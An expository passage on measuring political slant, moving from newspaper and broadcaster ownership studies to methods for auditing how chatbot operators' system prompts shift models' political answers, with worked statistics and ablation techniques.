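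### Outlets that change owner

A sale allows a more direct test because the owner changes while the outlet's name, audience and most of its staff initially stay the same. In September 2017, Sinclair Broadcast Group, which owned nearly 200 US television stations and had a reputation for conservative coverage, completed its purchase of Bonten Media Group's stations. Ten of these stations, in seven local markets, produced their own news.

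Comparing the stations' news before and after the sale would not be enough. The news itself changed that autumn, when hurricanes took up much of the coverage, and politics might have changed as well. Economists deal with this by subtracting the change at similar outlets that nobody bought, a method called *difference-in-differences*:

effect = (after − before, bought stations) − (after − before, other stations in the same markets)

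If the bought stations moved 5 points to the right and their local rivals moved 2, the estimated effect of the sale would be 3 points. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without the sale. This can't be tested directly, but similar trends before the sale make it more believable. The Bonten stations had followed their rivals closely during the summer.

After the sale, the language of the bought stations' national political coverage moved to the right by 0.023 on a scale calibrated on members of Congress. That shift is small compared with the differences between politicians, but it is about one standard deviation among local stations. Before the sale, the bought stations had been slightly to the left of their rivals.

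Viewer demand apparently did not drive the change. If Sinclair had been correcting a mismatch between the stations and their viewers, the audience should have grown. The stations Sinclair bought instead lost about 600 households per programme relative to their rivals, from a typical audience of about 25,000. The loss could be due to chance, but the data rule out a gain of more than about 700.

The shift to the right may not have been entirely politically motivated, however. National politics also took up about 3 percentage points more of the stations' news, mostly replacing local politics. Sinclair could produce a national segment once and broadcast it on many stations, which is cheaper than paying local reporters. Coverage of scandals around President Trump, which a partisan owner might have wanted to avoid, grew about as much as coverage of foreign policy. The comparison measures how the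 new owner changed the news, but it doesn't show why.

### Why the two results can both be right

The newspaper study measures how much of the variation between outlets follows ownership, while the Sinclair comparison measures what one owner did to the stations it bought. One owner can have a large effect even if most owners have almost none. Suppose that one newspaper in 25 has an owner who pushes its slant one standard deviation to the right, and that the other owners leave their newspapers alone. The variance of the owner effect, measured in squared standard deviations, would then be

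0.04 × 0.96 × 1² = 0.038

so owners would explain about 4% of the variation in slant. This is what Gentzkow and Shapiro found, although their estimate is uncertain enough to allow anything from zero to about 13%. A low percentage is therefore no evidence that a particular owner is harmless. It may only mean that most owners choose to follow their readers.

Outlets also differ in what they lose by ignoring their audience. A local newspaper that moves away from its readers' politics may lose sales, whereas people who watch local television for the weather and sport may put up with politics they don't like, or take years to leave. Stations that Sinclair had owned for longer were watched by about 7,000 fewer households per programme than rivals in the same market, though other differences between the stations could have contributed.

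A new owner does not always change an outlet's slant. Gentzkow and Shapiro examined three large newspaper sales between 2000 and 2005 and found no clear sign that the papers moved towards the average slant of the buyer's other newspapers. Sales that attract attention, such as those to an owner with known political views, probably overstate a typical owner's influence.

### Journalists who change employer

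Neither comparison separates an outlet's editorial policy from the preferences of the people who work there. A conservative channel might tell its presenters to invite conservative guests, or it might hire presenters who would invite them anyway. To distinguish these explanations, *Hosting Media Bias* (Cagé, Hengel and colleagues, 2024) follows presenters who worked for more than one French broadcaster.

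Their data cover 2.1 million television and radio shows. They classified guests by political group, using election records, government posts, think-tank membership and public endorsements, and measured slant by how much airtime each group received. The main analysis covers 12 television channels and six radio stations between 2005 and 2019. In that period, 4,456 hosts, including reporters as well as presenters, appeared on at least two outlets.

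Economists can separate a host's influence from a channel's by studying hosts who moved between channels. Suppose Claire, on channel A, gives right-wing guests 30% of her political airtime, and Paul, on channel B, gives them 60%. The 30-point gap could come entirely from the channels or entirely from the hosts. Then Claire moves to channel B and gives right-wing guests 50%. Since Claire is the same person, her 20-point change is the effect of the channel. The remaining 10-point gap between her and Paul is the difference between the hosts.

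With thousands of hosts, Cagé and colleagues did the same calculation by fitting an equation:

airtime share = host effect + channel effect + time effect + error

Economists call these terms *fixed effects*. Each host gets one number, which stays the same when the host changes jobs. Each channel gets a number that applies to everyone who works there, and the French study lets it change every two years in case the channel's policy changes. The time effect covers anything that affects all television or all radio at a given hour of a given week, such as an election or a minister's resignation. Hosts who never change channels help to estimate the other numbers, but hosts on different channels can be compared only because some hosts do move.

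This works only if hosts don't change jobs because their own politics are changing. If Claire had become more conservative and moved to channel B for that reason, the equation would wrongly attribute her change to the channel. Cagé and colleagues checked the weeks before each move and found that hosts' choice of guests did not drift towards the new employer's, but changed suddenly after the move. When a host moved to a channel that gave right-wing guests 10 points more of its political airtime, the host's own share rose by about 8 points. A simpler comparison of two weeks before and two weeks after the move gave about 7 points for right-wing guests but only 4 for left-wing ones.

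The equation also assumes that a channel shifts every host by the same amount. If some hosts resisted a channel's policy much more than others, the equation would fit some pairs of host and channel badly. Cagé and colleagues found only small errors of this kind.

They then calculated how much of the difference between channels came from each source. This is harder than it sounds, because hosts may choose channels that suit them. Suppose one channel's policy pushes right-wing airtime 10 points above the average and its hosts would add another 5, while a second channel is 10 points below the average and its hosts take off another 5. The variance of the total is

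15² = 10² + 5² + 2 × 10 × 5 = 100 + 25 + 100 = 225

The channels' policies account for 100 of the 225 and the hosts for 25. The other 100 arises because right-leaning hosts work for the right-leaning channel. Economists call this *sorting*, and its contribution can't be attributed to the hosts or the channels alone.

In the French data, channel policy accounted for about 80% of the differences in which political side received airtime, after removing the time effects. Hosts' own tendencies accounted for less than 10%, and sorting for around 10%. For the share of all guests who were political, channel policy accounted for 40% of the differences, sorting for 40% and hosts for 20%. Hosts seem to specialise in politics or entertainment, but those who cover politics mostly follow their channel's line. A newer version of the study, *Political Bias in the Media* (Cagé, Hengel and colleagues, 2025),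 attributes about three-quarters of the differences in political coverage to outlets.

Owners may matter more for French channels than for US newspapers. Channels with the same owner differed in how much politics they covered but tended to favour the same political side. The channels all broadcast nationally, so differences between local audiences cannot explain their slant.

#### The Bolloré takeover

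The French data also include a change of owner. In 2015 the billionaire Vincent Bolloré took control of Vivendi, the parent company of the television channels Canal+, C8 and CNews. Compared with other broadcasters, these channels increased the radical right's share of political airtime by 2.0 percentage points in roughly the first two years and by 5.3 points in the next two. The radical right's share on the other outlets was 7.6%.

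To see how this happened, Cagé and colleagues repeated the comparison with a separate fixed effect for each host on each channel, so that they compared each host only with the same host before the takeover. The later increase was then 3.2 points, so roughly three-fifths of the change came from hosts who stayed and invited different guests. Most of the rest probably came from new hosts replacing old ones. Hosts on the three channels became about 15 percentage points less likely to still be there a year later, compared with a normal rate of 51%, and journalists left in especially large numbers. The 2025 version adds salary data and finds that the hosts' compliance cost the new owner almost nothing.

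Cagé and colleagues estimated a smaller shift when they counted only politicians and left out activists, think-tank staff and other politically engaged guests. French broadcasting rules on political balance cover politicians' speaking time but not that of the other guests, so an owner can slant a channel most easily through its choice of those guests.

#### American journalists

Research on written news in the US gives journalists a larger role. Chicago Booth's *The People Behind the Headlines* (2025) describes a study by the economists Jacob Conway and Levi Boxell, who trained a language model on over 100,000 articles that elected officials shared on social media. From an article's text, the model estimates whether a Republican or a Democrat is more likely to share it. Journalists who changed employers kept a significant part of their slant, and their preferences alone accounted for nearly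 16% of the differences between outlets. Conway and Boxell still conclude that outlets matter more than journalists.

Srinivasan (2021), in *Do Journalists Drive Media Slant?*, studied 1,091 journalists who had written for more than one of eight US news sites. On average, the slant of their articles did not change when they wrote for a more conservative or more liberal outlet. But for those who covered politics or wrote opinion pieces, it changed by almost exactly the difference in slant between the outlets.

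This fits the French results better than the average suggests. A fashion writer who moves to a conservative newspaper may have no reason to write differently, while an editor can easily see whether a political article follows the outlet's line. Srinivasan's average also relies mostly on moves between similar outlets, typically 0.01 to 0.03 apart on a scale that puts the New York Times and Fox News about 0.1 apart. It is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to a journalist who moved between those two.

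### Operators as owners, models as journalists

A chatbot's operator resembles a newspaper's owner or editor, and the underlying model resembles a journalist. Srinivasan uses a simple formula for an editor and a journalist with different politics, and it also works for a chatbot:

s = βφ + (1 − β)μ

In the newsroom, φ is the slant the outlet wants, μ is the slant the journalist would choose, and β is the outlet's control over the result, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). For a chatbot, φ is the slant the operator aims for in its instructions, and μ is the slant of the underlying model. If the model scores −40, the operator aims for +10, and β is 0.5, the product scores −15.

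Subtracting the model's own score gives the operator effect:

s − μ = β(φ − μ)

In the example this is 25 points to the right. If β stayed the same, the same instructions would move a model that scores −10 by only 10 points. The equation in the French study can't represent this difference, because it assumes that a channel shifts every host equally. An auditor who uses that equation for chatbots should check whether the same instructions move different models by the same amount.

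Each of the economists' comparisons has a counterpart for chatbots, though other things can differ in each case.

| News comparison | Chatbot counterpart | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers with the same owner | One operator's products built on different models | The products' purposes and users |
| An outlet before and after a takeover | One product before and after the operator rewrites its instructions | The model version, the news and the search results |
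| A journalist at two outlets | One model in two operators' products | Search tools, memory and other settings |

### Where the analogy fails

Economists need fixed effects and comparison groups because they never see the same article written under two owners. When Claire changes channels, the news and her audience are different, and she may have changed too. An auditor can ask a model the same question with and without the operator's instructions, seconds apart and with every other setting the same. Neither answer affects the other. The auditor therefore doesn't have to assume that two groups would have followed the same trend, or that people changed employers for reasons unrelated to their politics.

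The departures after the Bolloré takeover have no real counterpart in a model audit either. Some of the hosts who disagreed with the new policy presumably left, so those who remained may have been unusually willing to follow it. A model can't leave, and if it fails to follow an instruction, the auditor will see that in its answers and can include it in the result.

Running a model twice can measure an operator's effect on its answers, but not the operator's motive. Gentzkow and Shapiro wanted to know whether newspapers are slanted because of what owners believe or what readers will buy. An operator might likewise tell its chatbot to sound conservative because its managers are conservative or because its customers are. The answers and the measured effect would be the same either way. To learn the motive, an auditor would need other evidence, such as whether the operator gives different instructions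 to products with different audiences, or whether it keeps instructions that drive users away.

Operators also choose which model to deploy, much as an editor chooses whom to hire. Suppose a conservative operator picks a model that scores −10 and writes instructions that move it 15 points to the right, so its product scores +5. Another operator picks a model that scores −30 and adds no political instructions. The products are 35 points apart, but 20 of those points come from the models and only 15 from the instructions. This is the sorting problem from the French study. If conservative operators tend to pick models that lean less to the left, simply comparing products will overstate the effect of their instructions.

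Whether the choice of model should count as the operator's influence depends on the purpose of the audit. Srinivasan calls hiring journalists for their politics "indirect control", and an operator that picks a model for its politics exercises the same kind of control. A customer might reasonably count that choice when deciding whom to hold responsible, but should leave it out when estimating what a new system prompt could fix, because deleting the conservative operator's instructions would close only 15 points of the 35-point gap.

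## Running the same model with and without the operator's instructions

An auditor can measure the operator's influence by asking the underlying model the same political questions under the operator's system prompt and under a *reference prompt*, which represents the absence of the operator's instructions. The auditor then subtracts one slant score from the other. In a rough version of this test, a business version of Grok without the public product's instructions gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

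### The operator effect

Let S(m, p, q) be the slant score of model m's answer to question q under system prompt p, on a scale from −100 (left) to +100 (right). For N questions, the *operator effect* is

E = (1/N) Σ [S(m, operator prompt, q) − S(m, reference prompt, q)]

A positive result means the instructions move the answers to the right. The number applies to one model, one pair of prompts and one set of questions. The reference prompt can be empty or contain neutral instructions, and that choice alone can change the result.

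The average can also hide opposite effects. If an operator's instructions move answers about immigration 30 points to the right and answers about healthcare 30 points to the left, the average effect would be zero on a test with equal numbers of questions on each topic. Effects do vary by topic. The nine models in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) changed their stance on some of 24 issues when the researchers varied the prompt, but kept it on many others. An auditor should therefore report the effect for each topic as well as the average.

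### Setting up the comparison

The model must be the same in both runs. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the auditor should request a dated version where one exists. She should also alternate between the two prompts, so that an unannounced update would affect both runs about equally. She has to keep the other settings the same, including the length limit and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. If the product searches the web, she can turn search off in both runs or supply both with the same results.

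The auditor should ask each question in identical words under both prompts, each time in a new conversation with no memory of earlier ones. Because a model can give different answers to the same question, the auditor should ask it several times under each prompt.

Whoever scores the answers should not know which prompt produced them. The auditor can shuffle the answers and remove obvious clues, such as the operator's name for the chatbot. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) had two language models from different developers score every answer and checked their scores against human coding. He also registered the study plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick the questions or scoring method that gives the most striking result.

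Refusals should be scored separately. Suppose a model answers ten questions about guns under the reference prompt, five with a score of −60 and five with a score of −20, for an average of −40. Under the operator's prompt, it refuses the five questions that scored −60 and answers the others as before. An auditor who ignores the refusals would get an average of −20 and report a 20-point move to the right, although the score of every question it still answers is unchanged. She can avoid this by calculating the effect only from questions the model answered under both prompts and reporting the change in the refusal rate separately. Timoneda also counts an answer that takes no position as a refusal. This choice matters in practice because, on abortion, Claude took a position 35% of the time with strongly conservative users and almost never with other users.

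The effect may also depend on who is asking. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations in which simulated users revealed randomly assigned political views before asking their question. GPT adapted its answers on abortion to every user's views, while Grok did so only for conservatives. An operator's instruction to agree with the user could therefore move answers left for liberals and right for conservatives, and these shifts could cancel out in the average. The auditor can detect this by giving some of her simulated users a political identity and comparing the two prompts separately for each group.

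### How precise the estimate is

Let d be the difference between the two scores for one question. The standard error, which measures how much the estimated effect would typically vary by chance from one set of questions to another, is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of questions. With 64 questions and a standard deviation of 24 points,

standard error = 24 / √64 = 3 points

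The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. An estimated effect of 10 points would have an interval of roughly 4 to 16, and the auditor could not distinguish an estimate below about 6 points from zero.

Using the same questions in both runs makes the estimate much more precise. Some topics draw far more left-leaning answers than others, so suppose that scores vary between questions with a standard deviation of 40 points under either prompt. If the auditor asked 64 questions under one prompt and 64 different ones under the other, the standard error would be √(40²/64 + 40²/64), or about 7.1 points. With the same questions, most of the variation between topics cancels. If the two scores for each question have a correlation of 0.82, the standard deviation of their differences is

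√(40² + 40² − 2 × 0.82 × 40 × 40) = 24

which gives the standard error of 3 points. Without pairing, she would need about 356 questions under each prompt to do as well.

Adding new questions usually lowers the standard error more than repeating existing ones. If the auditor collected four answers to each question under each prompt, and repeated answers to one question vary with a standard deviation of 24 points, this randomness adds 2 × 24²/4 = 288 to the variance of the differences, half of the total of 24² = 576. The other half arises because the instructions affect some questions more than others, and repetition can't reduce it. Collecting eight answers per question would lower the standard error from 3 to 2.6 points. Doubling the number of questions instead would require the same number of answers and lower it to 2.1.

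This assumes that the questions are independent. If the 64 questions cover 16 topics, with four questions on each, an instruction about immigration may shift the answers to all four immigration questions together. The auditor should then average the differences within each topic and treat the 16 averages as her data. If these have a standard deviation of 16 points, the standard error is 16 / √16 = 4 points rather than 3.

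### A test of Anthropic's instructions

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison with a real operator's prompt. Anthropic adds published instructions about political even-handedness to conversations on claude.ai, but not to requests sent through its API. Phan and colleagues used the API to send Claude Opus 4.7 the same requests with and without those instructions.

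They wrote 1,000 pairs of requests covering 50 pairs of opposing topics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. Each request asked the model to praise or criticise a topic, for example by arguing that it is good or giving evidence that it is bad. GPT-5.5 then graded the answers on *sentiment consistency*, which measures whether the model used similar rhetoric for both sides, and *helpfulness consistency*, which measures how fully it did what the user asked.

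| Measure | Without instructions | With instructions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency | 39.3% | 50.8% | +11.5 |
| Helpfulness consistency | 64.3% | 52.4% | −11.9 |
| Average | 51.8% | 51.6% | −0.2 |

Anthropic's instructions made Claude's rhetoric more even, but many answers that had been fully helpful became only partly helpful. An auditor who looked only at the average would conclude that the instructions had almost no effect. Neither measure records which side the answers favour, so the test cannot measure how far the instructions move answers left or right. The test also imitates the website instead of using it, so it would miss anything else the website does differently.

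### Two models with the same instructions

Suppose an operator tries the same instructions on two models:

| | Reference prompt | Operator's instructions | Operator effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −30 | −10 | +20 |
| Model B | −5 | +35 | +40 |

The 20-point difference between the two effects is the *interaction*. The gap between the models grows from 25 points to 45, whereas the formula for editors and journalists implies that equal control over both models would have narrowed it. If the operator was aiming for +50, model A moved 25% of the way there and model B moved 73%.

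Now suppose that a journalist compares model A without instructions, at −30, with the operator's product, which uses model B and scores +35. The gap is 65 points, and she wants to know how much of it comes from the instructions. One way to find out is to change the model first and then add the instructions:

−30 → −5 → +35

The change of model accounts for 25 points and the instructions for 40. She could equally well add the instructions first and then change the model:

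−30 → −10 → +35

Now the instructions account for 20 points and the model for 45. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the 20-point interaction occurs only when model B has the instructions, and each calculation includes it in the effect of whichever change comes last. Averaging the two gives 35 points for the model and 30 for the instructions, which splits the interaction equally.

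Economists face the same problem when they study wage gaps. In 1973 Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published a method, the *Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition*, that splits the gap between two groups' average wages into two parts. One part comes from differences in characteristics such as experience, and the other from differences in what employers pay for the same characteristics. Suppose men average 10 years of experience and earn $3 an hour for each year, while women average 8 years and earn $2 for each. Men then earn $30 an hour and women $16, a gap of $14. At the women's rate, the men's two extra years account for $4 of the gap, and the difference in rates accounts for the other $10. At the men's rate, the split is $6 and $8. The interaction is the $2 that counts toward rates in the first calculation and toward experience in the second.

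The economist has to estimate what women would earn at men's rates because nobody observes it. A chatbot auditor can run all four combinations of model and instructions, but more data will not settle how to divide the interaction between them. That depends on her question. If she wants to know what would happen if the operator deleted its instructions, the product would move 40 points to the left, and no averaging is needed. If the operator plans to use the same instructions with model A, the relevant effect is 20 points. Averaging the two effects is useful only for dividing a gap between two products that differ in both model and instructions, and she should then report the interaction beside the average.

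### How far a system prompt can move a model

The persona experiment by Bućan and colleagues shows how far a system prompt can move a model. Seven models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek v3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview) gave a total of 63,700 answers under 12 personas and a baseline. Each persona was a description of 70 to 250 words that addressed the model in phrases such as "You believe". The personas were economically left-wing, economically right-wing, socially libertarian or socially authoritarian, each in a moderate, a stronger and an extreme version.

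The models chose one of five replies, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and Bućan and colleagues converted these into scores from 0 to 100 on several political scales. Their breakdown of the variation in the scores also includes the interaction:

| Source of variation | Economic scale | Social scale |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 88.2% | 93.1% |
| Model | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| Interaction of persona and model | 8.4% | 5.1% |

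The interaction between model and persona was three to seven times as large as the models' own share, so the models differed more in how they responded to particular personas than in their average position. On average, Kimi and Qwen moved about 33 points from their baselines and DeepSeek moved 24, although the estimates are too uncertain to rank models with similar results.

More forceful prompts did not always have a larger effect. On the economic scale, five of the seven models scored further left under the second most extreme left-wing persona than under the most extreme one. An auditor therefore can't judge the size of an operator's effect from how strongly its instructions are worded.

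The personas also changed answers on subjects they did not mention. In a follow-up test, Bućan and colleagues wrote four personas with views on economics and the power of government but no views on social tradition. Each model's score for social tradition still varied by 32 to 62 points across the four personas. The authoritarian, economically right-wing persona moved every model to the traditional side of the scale. An auditor should therefore ask about social issues such as abortion even if the operator's prompt mentions only economic ones such as taxes.

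Two models given the same instructions may not change the same answers. The changes in individual answers were similar across models under the extreme personas, with average correlations between 0.66 and 0.81, but less similar under the moderate personas, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.46. Most operators' instructions are probably closer to the moderate personas, so testing a prompt on one model is a poor guide to which answers it will change on another.

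#### Distance moved and closeness to the target

The extreme right-wing economic persona moved the models 52 points on average, while its left-wing counterpart moved them 38. Six of the seven models started on the economic left, so they had further to move to reach the right-wing target. The larger shift therefore does not necessarily mean that models follow right-wing instructions more readily. On average, they ended 8 points from the left-wing target and 11 from the right-wing one.

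On the scale for government power, the extreme authoritarian persona had more effect than the extreme libertarian one, even after allowing for where the models started. The scale runs from 0 (most authoritarian) to 100 (most libertarian), and the models started at about 56. The authoritarian persona moved them down by 50 points, or 89% of the available distance. The libertarian persona moved them up by 29 points, or 67% of the distance available in that direction.

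The operator effect corresponds to the distance that Bućan and colleagues measured, except that it has a sign, so random changes to the left and right tend to cancel over many questions. Their distance combines two scales and is never negative, so a prompt with no political effect would still appear to move the model a little. When they gave DeepSeek a politically neutral persona of the same length as the extreme ones, it moved 3.9 points, compared with an average of 37.8 for the extreme personas. Prompt length therefore explains little of the result, but a distance of 3 or 4 points on this measure is not evidence of slant.

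#### Neutral answers

Without a persona, the models chose the neutral reply 38% of the time, with rates ranging from 6% for Gemini to 82% for Qwen. They chose it 2% of the time under the extreme left-wing economic persona and less than 1% of the time under the extreme authoritarian and libertarian personas.

Some of the measured movement may therefore come from models taking sides on questions they would otherwise answer neutrally, rather than switching sides. Suppose a model gives neutral answers, scored 0, to 80% of questions and left-leaning answers, scored −50, to the rest. Its average is −10. If an operator tells it always to choose a side, and it also scores −50 on the questions it had answered neutrally, its average falls to −50. The operator effect is 40 points to the left, although the instruction favours neither side. The effect on users is real, but an auditor can explain how it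 arises by also reporting the share of neutral answers.

The questionnaire probably exaggerates some effects. A model that must choose one of five replies can't say that it mostly agrees but sees a problem, and a small change in its reasoning may move it from "neutral" to "agree". Bućan and colleagues did not test written answers. To check whether the format was suppressing refusals, they gave DeepSeek explicit permission to refuse, and it refused only 5 of 420 questions. They did not repeat this check on the other six models.

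### Why a share of variance is not an operator effect

In the audit mentioned earlier, Sakhawat and colleagues gave seven models ten prompts that differed only in how they introduced each statement. One began "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and another "How do you feel about the following proposition". The choice of model accounted for more than 90% of the variation on most scales, and the prompt accounted for less than 2%.

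A model's share of the variance is the variation between the models' average scores, divided by all the variation in the experiment. It therefore depends on what else the experimenter chose to vary. In the example with models A and B, the model accounts for 55% of the variation in the four scores, the prompt for 40% and the interaction for 4.5%. Now suppose the auditor adds two extreme personas, one that moves both models to −90 and one that moves both to +90:

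| | Model's share | Prompt's share | Interaction | Operator effect on A | Operator effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two original prompts | 55% | 40% | 4.5% | +20 | +40 |
| With two extreme personas added | 2% | 96% | 2% | +20 | +40 |

The model's share falls from more than half to almost nothing, although neither the models nor the operator's instructions have changed. Replacing the operator's instructions with ten rewordings of the reference prompt would instead raise the model's share to nearly 100%.

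A share of the variance also doesn't show how large an effect is. Sakhawat and colleagues tested seven models on the economic scale of the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to 10. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged +3.0, while the other six averaged between −6.3 and −2.5. Leaving Grok out would reduce the variance between models by more than four-fifths, but differences between models would still account for about 97% of the total variance, because rewording the introduction had so little effect.

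The model's share was lower on one scale, which measures attitudes to authority, where the model accounted for 73% of the variation and the wording for 1%. The remaining 26% could be random, or it could come from models responding differently to particular wordings. Sakhawat and colleagues can't tell which, because they ran each combination of model and wording only once. An auditor who wants to measure that interaction has to run each combination more than once.

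*Clash of Languages* (2026) compared models' answers across languages and found that the language accounted for about five times as much variation as the model did. Most of the language effect depended on the topic.

None of these studies estimates the effect of a particular operator's actual instructions. Those instructions might move a model by 40 points or not at all, and the only way to find out is to run the model with and without them.

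### Instructions in the system prompt and in the user's message

Not every model follows a political system prompt. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models, most of them small, 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. In one experiment the system prompt told the model to take a left or right position, and in another it also listed positions on nine topics, such as gun control and healthcare. Most of the models, including GPT-4.1, changed few answers. The clearest exceptions were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and a small version of Gemma.

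Bianchi and colleagues then kept the system prompt unchanged and put four sample questions with left-wing or right-wing answers in the user's message. This had a much larger effect, especially on economic questions, and more examples produced larger shifts.

The user's message could have had more effect than the system prompts because of where it appeared or what it contained. The system prompts described political positions, while the user's message contained worked examples in the same format as the test. A researcher would have to put identical text in both places to separate these explanations, so the result does not show that users generally influence models more than operators do.

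Several differences could explain the contrast with Bućan and colleagues, whose system prompts shifted the answers of all seven models. Their personas were much longer than a one-sentence instruction to take the left's side, their models were mostly larger, and a choice of five replies can register smaller changes than a choice of "yes" or "no". An operator effect measured on a small, cheap model may therefore be a poor guide to the effect on the product's own model.

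Bianchi and colleagues also found a problem with the questions. In the original test, "yes" always meant support for more freedom. When they reversed the questions so that "yes" meant support for less, most models moved in the opposite direction to the one expected from their political examples. The researchers suspect that the models had seen similar questionnaires in training. The examples may instead have made the models more or less likely to say "yes" in general, which would look like shifts in opposite political directions on the two tests. An auditor who uses agree-or-disagree questions should word half of them each way, so that a general tendency to agree cancels out.

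### Tracing slant to particular lines

Once the auditor has found an operator effect, she may want to know which instructions cause it. Asking the model is unlikely to help. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), researchers added a note to the system prompt that gave the answer to the user's question. Qwen3-8B, a small model, gave the correct answer only 5% of the time when the note was wrong, so it was clearly relying on the note. The researchers then trained it to recognise what had influenced its answers. This worked for some kinds of information, but the trained model named the note as an influence in only 2% of the cases where the note had changed its answer. Larger models may do better.

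A more reliable method is an *ablation*, which means removing part of the prompt, running the questions again and seeing how much the score changes. xAI used this method in July 2025 to investigate offensive posts by Grok. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the posts followed an update that accidentally brought back old instructions. The software developer Willison (2025) reproduces the statement in which xAI blames three instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. Those two have no political content, so an auditor who only read the prompt might not have suspected them.

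To test each line of a 20-line prompt once, an auditor who uses 64 questions and four repetitions needs 64 × 4 × 20 = 5,120 answers, plus 256 for the full prompt. If she is concerned that a shorter prompt could itself affect the answers, she should replace each deleted line with neutral text of similar length.

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, turned this method into an automatic search. Their program replaces one word or sentence of a prompt with underscores, generates several new answers and has another model classify them. If this lowers the share of, say, right-leaning answers below a chosen threshold, the program reports the hidden part as an explanation. It then tries combinations of parts that had too little effect alone.

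They tested the method on news headlines, which two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, expanded into articles. With the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", each model produced a right-leaning article in 8 of 10 attempts. For OLMo, hiding "Trump" reduced this to 0 of 10, which is plausible, but hiding the word "to" also reduced it to 1 of 10. For Llama, hiding "after" reduced it to 3 of 10.

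Ten attempts are too few to be confident about the effect of any one word. Suppose that a model produces right-leaning articles from a headline 60% of the time and that hiding a word makes no difference. The chance of getting fewer than 5 right-leaning articles in 10 attempts is about 17%. For a headline of ten words, the chance that at least one word would falsely appear to matter is about 84%. Similarly, if an auditor tests each line of a 20-line system prompt at the usual 5% significance level, she should expect one false positive on average even if none of the lines has any effect.

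Testing the suspected words on new material gives much better evidence, and Goethals and colleagues also did this. They took the 20 words their program had identified most often and found 100 unused headlines that contained many of them. OLMo produced right-leaning articles from these headlines 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for headlines chosen at random. When they replaced the 20 words with synonyms, the rate fell to 31.4%. An auditor can test an operator's prompt the same way, using one set of questions to find suspicious lines and another to confirm them.

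Removing one line at a time can also miss lines that have the same effect. Suppose a prompt contains both "defend traditional values" and "give conservative arguments more weight", and either alone would move the answers 25 points to the right. Removing one leaves the other in place, so the score does not change and both lines appear harmless. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the prompt for an arithmetic puzzle told the model to convert its answer to another unit and to report a smaller number than it had calculated. Removing the smaller-number instruction changed none of five answers, but when the researchers removed only the unit instruction, one of the five followed the smaller-number instruction.

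The auditor can also look for such lines by adding each line on its own to the reference prompt. In the example of the two conservative instructions, each would then show its full effect of 25 points. Testing every combination is impractical, since 20 lines have more than a million combinations. She can run fewer tests by grouping lines on the same subject, removing each group as a whole, and testing individual lines only in the groups that change the score.

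## Choosing the reference points

An auditor needs two reference points to report that a chatbot leans 30 points to the left and that its operator moved it 20 points to the right. The *scale zero* is the point on the political scale that she treats as neutral, such as the position of the median voter. The *reference prompt* is the prompt she uses to represent the absence of the operator's instructions. People easily confuse the two because both sound like a "neutral baseline", but a prompt without political content can still produce slanted answers. Theיscale zero affects the reported lean, and the reference prompt affects the reported size of the operator's shift.

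### What each choice changes

Suppose that a model scores −30 with an empty prompt and −10 with the operator's instructions, measured from the centre of the US Congress. On the same scale, the median US voter might score +15 and the centre of a more left-wing country's parliament −25. To move the zero to one of these points, the auditor subtracts that point's position from every score:

| | Zero at the centre of Congress | Zero at the median voter | Zero at the foreign parliament |
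|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt (baseline lean) | −30 | −45 | −5 |
| Operator's instructions | −10 | −25 | +15 |
| Operator effect | +20 | +20 | +20 |

If z is the position of the new zero, it cancels out of the operator effect:

(product − z) − (reference − z) = product − reference

The choice of zero cancels even if the auditor sets a different one for each topic, as long as she asks the same questions in both runs. It does not cancel if she measures only the distance from zero, ignoring direction. In the example, the operator's instructions move the model from 30 points to 10 points away from the centre of Congress, but from 5 points to 15 points away from the centre of the foreign parliament. She can say that the operator moved the answers 20 points to the right without deciding what is neutral, but she has to decide that before she can say whether the operator made them more neutral.

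A different reference prompt does change the operator effect. In this invented example, the product always scores −10:

| Reference prompt | Its score | Operator effect | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −30 | +20 | What do all the operator's instructions do together? |
| "You are a helpful assistant" | −28 | +18 | How does the product differ from a generic chatbot built on the same model? |
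| Neutral text of equal length | −24 | +14 | How much of the effect comes from the content of the instructions? |
| Developer's default prompt | −20 | +10 | How does the product differ from the developer's own chatbot? |
| Operator's previous prompt | −12 | +2 | What did the latest edit change? |

All five effects are correct. If the auditor publishes the scores as well as the differences, readers can calculate whichever effect they need.

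### Choosing a reference prompt

An empty prompt is the easiest reference point to describe, but it is not always easy to produce. The software that formats messages for some open models adds its own text if the system prompt is missing. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5, it adds a statement that the model is Qwen and a helpful assistant. Sending an empty system prompt can therefore be a different test from sending none, so the auditor should check the text that reaches the model.

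The prompt "You are a helpful assistant" avoids this problem because it replaces any default text. It also resembles the prompts of many small products, which contain a line or two of instructions and no political content.

The developer's default prompt is the natural reference point for a customer choosing between the operator's product and the developer's own chatbot. But that prompt may contain political instructions. Anthropic's even-handedness instructions made Claude's rhetoric noticeably more even in the test by Phan and colleagues. If another company builds a product on Claude without those instructions, a comparison with Anthropic's prompt would attribute the effect of their absence to that company. This is reasonable for measuring how the two products differ, but misleading for measuring what the company's own instructions do.

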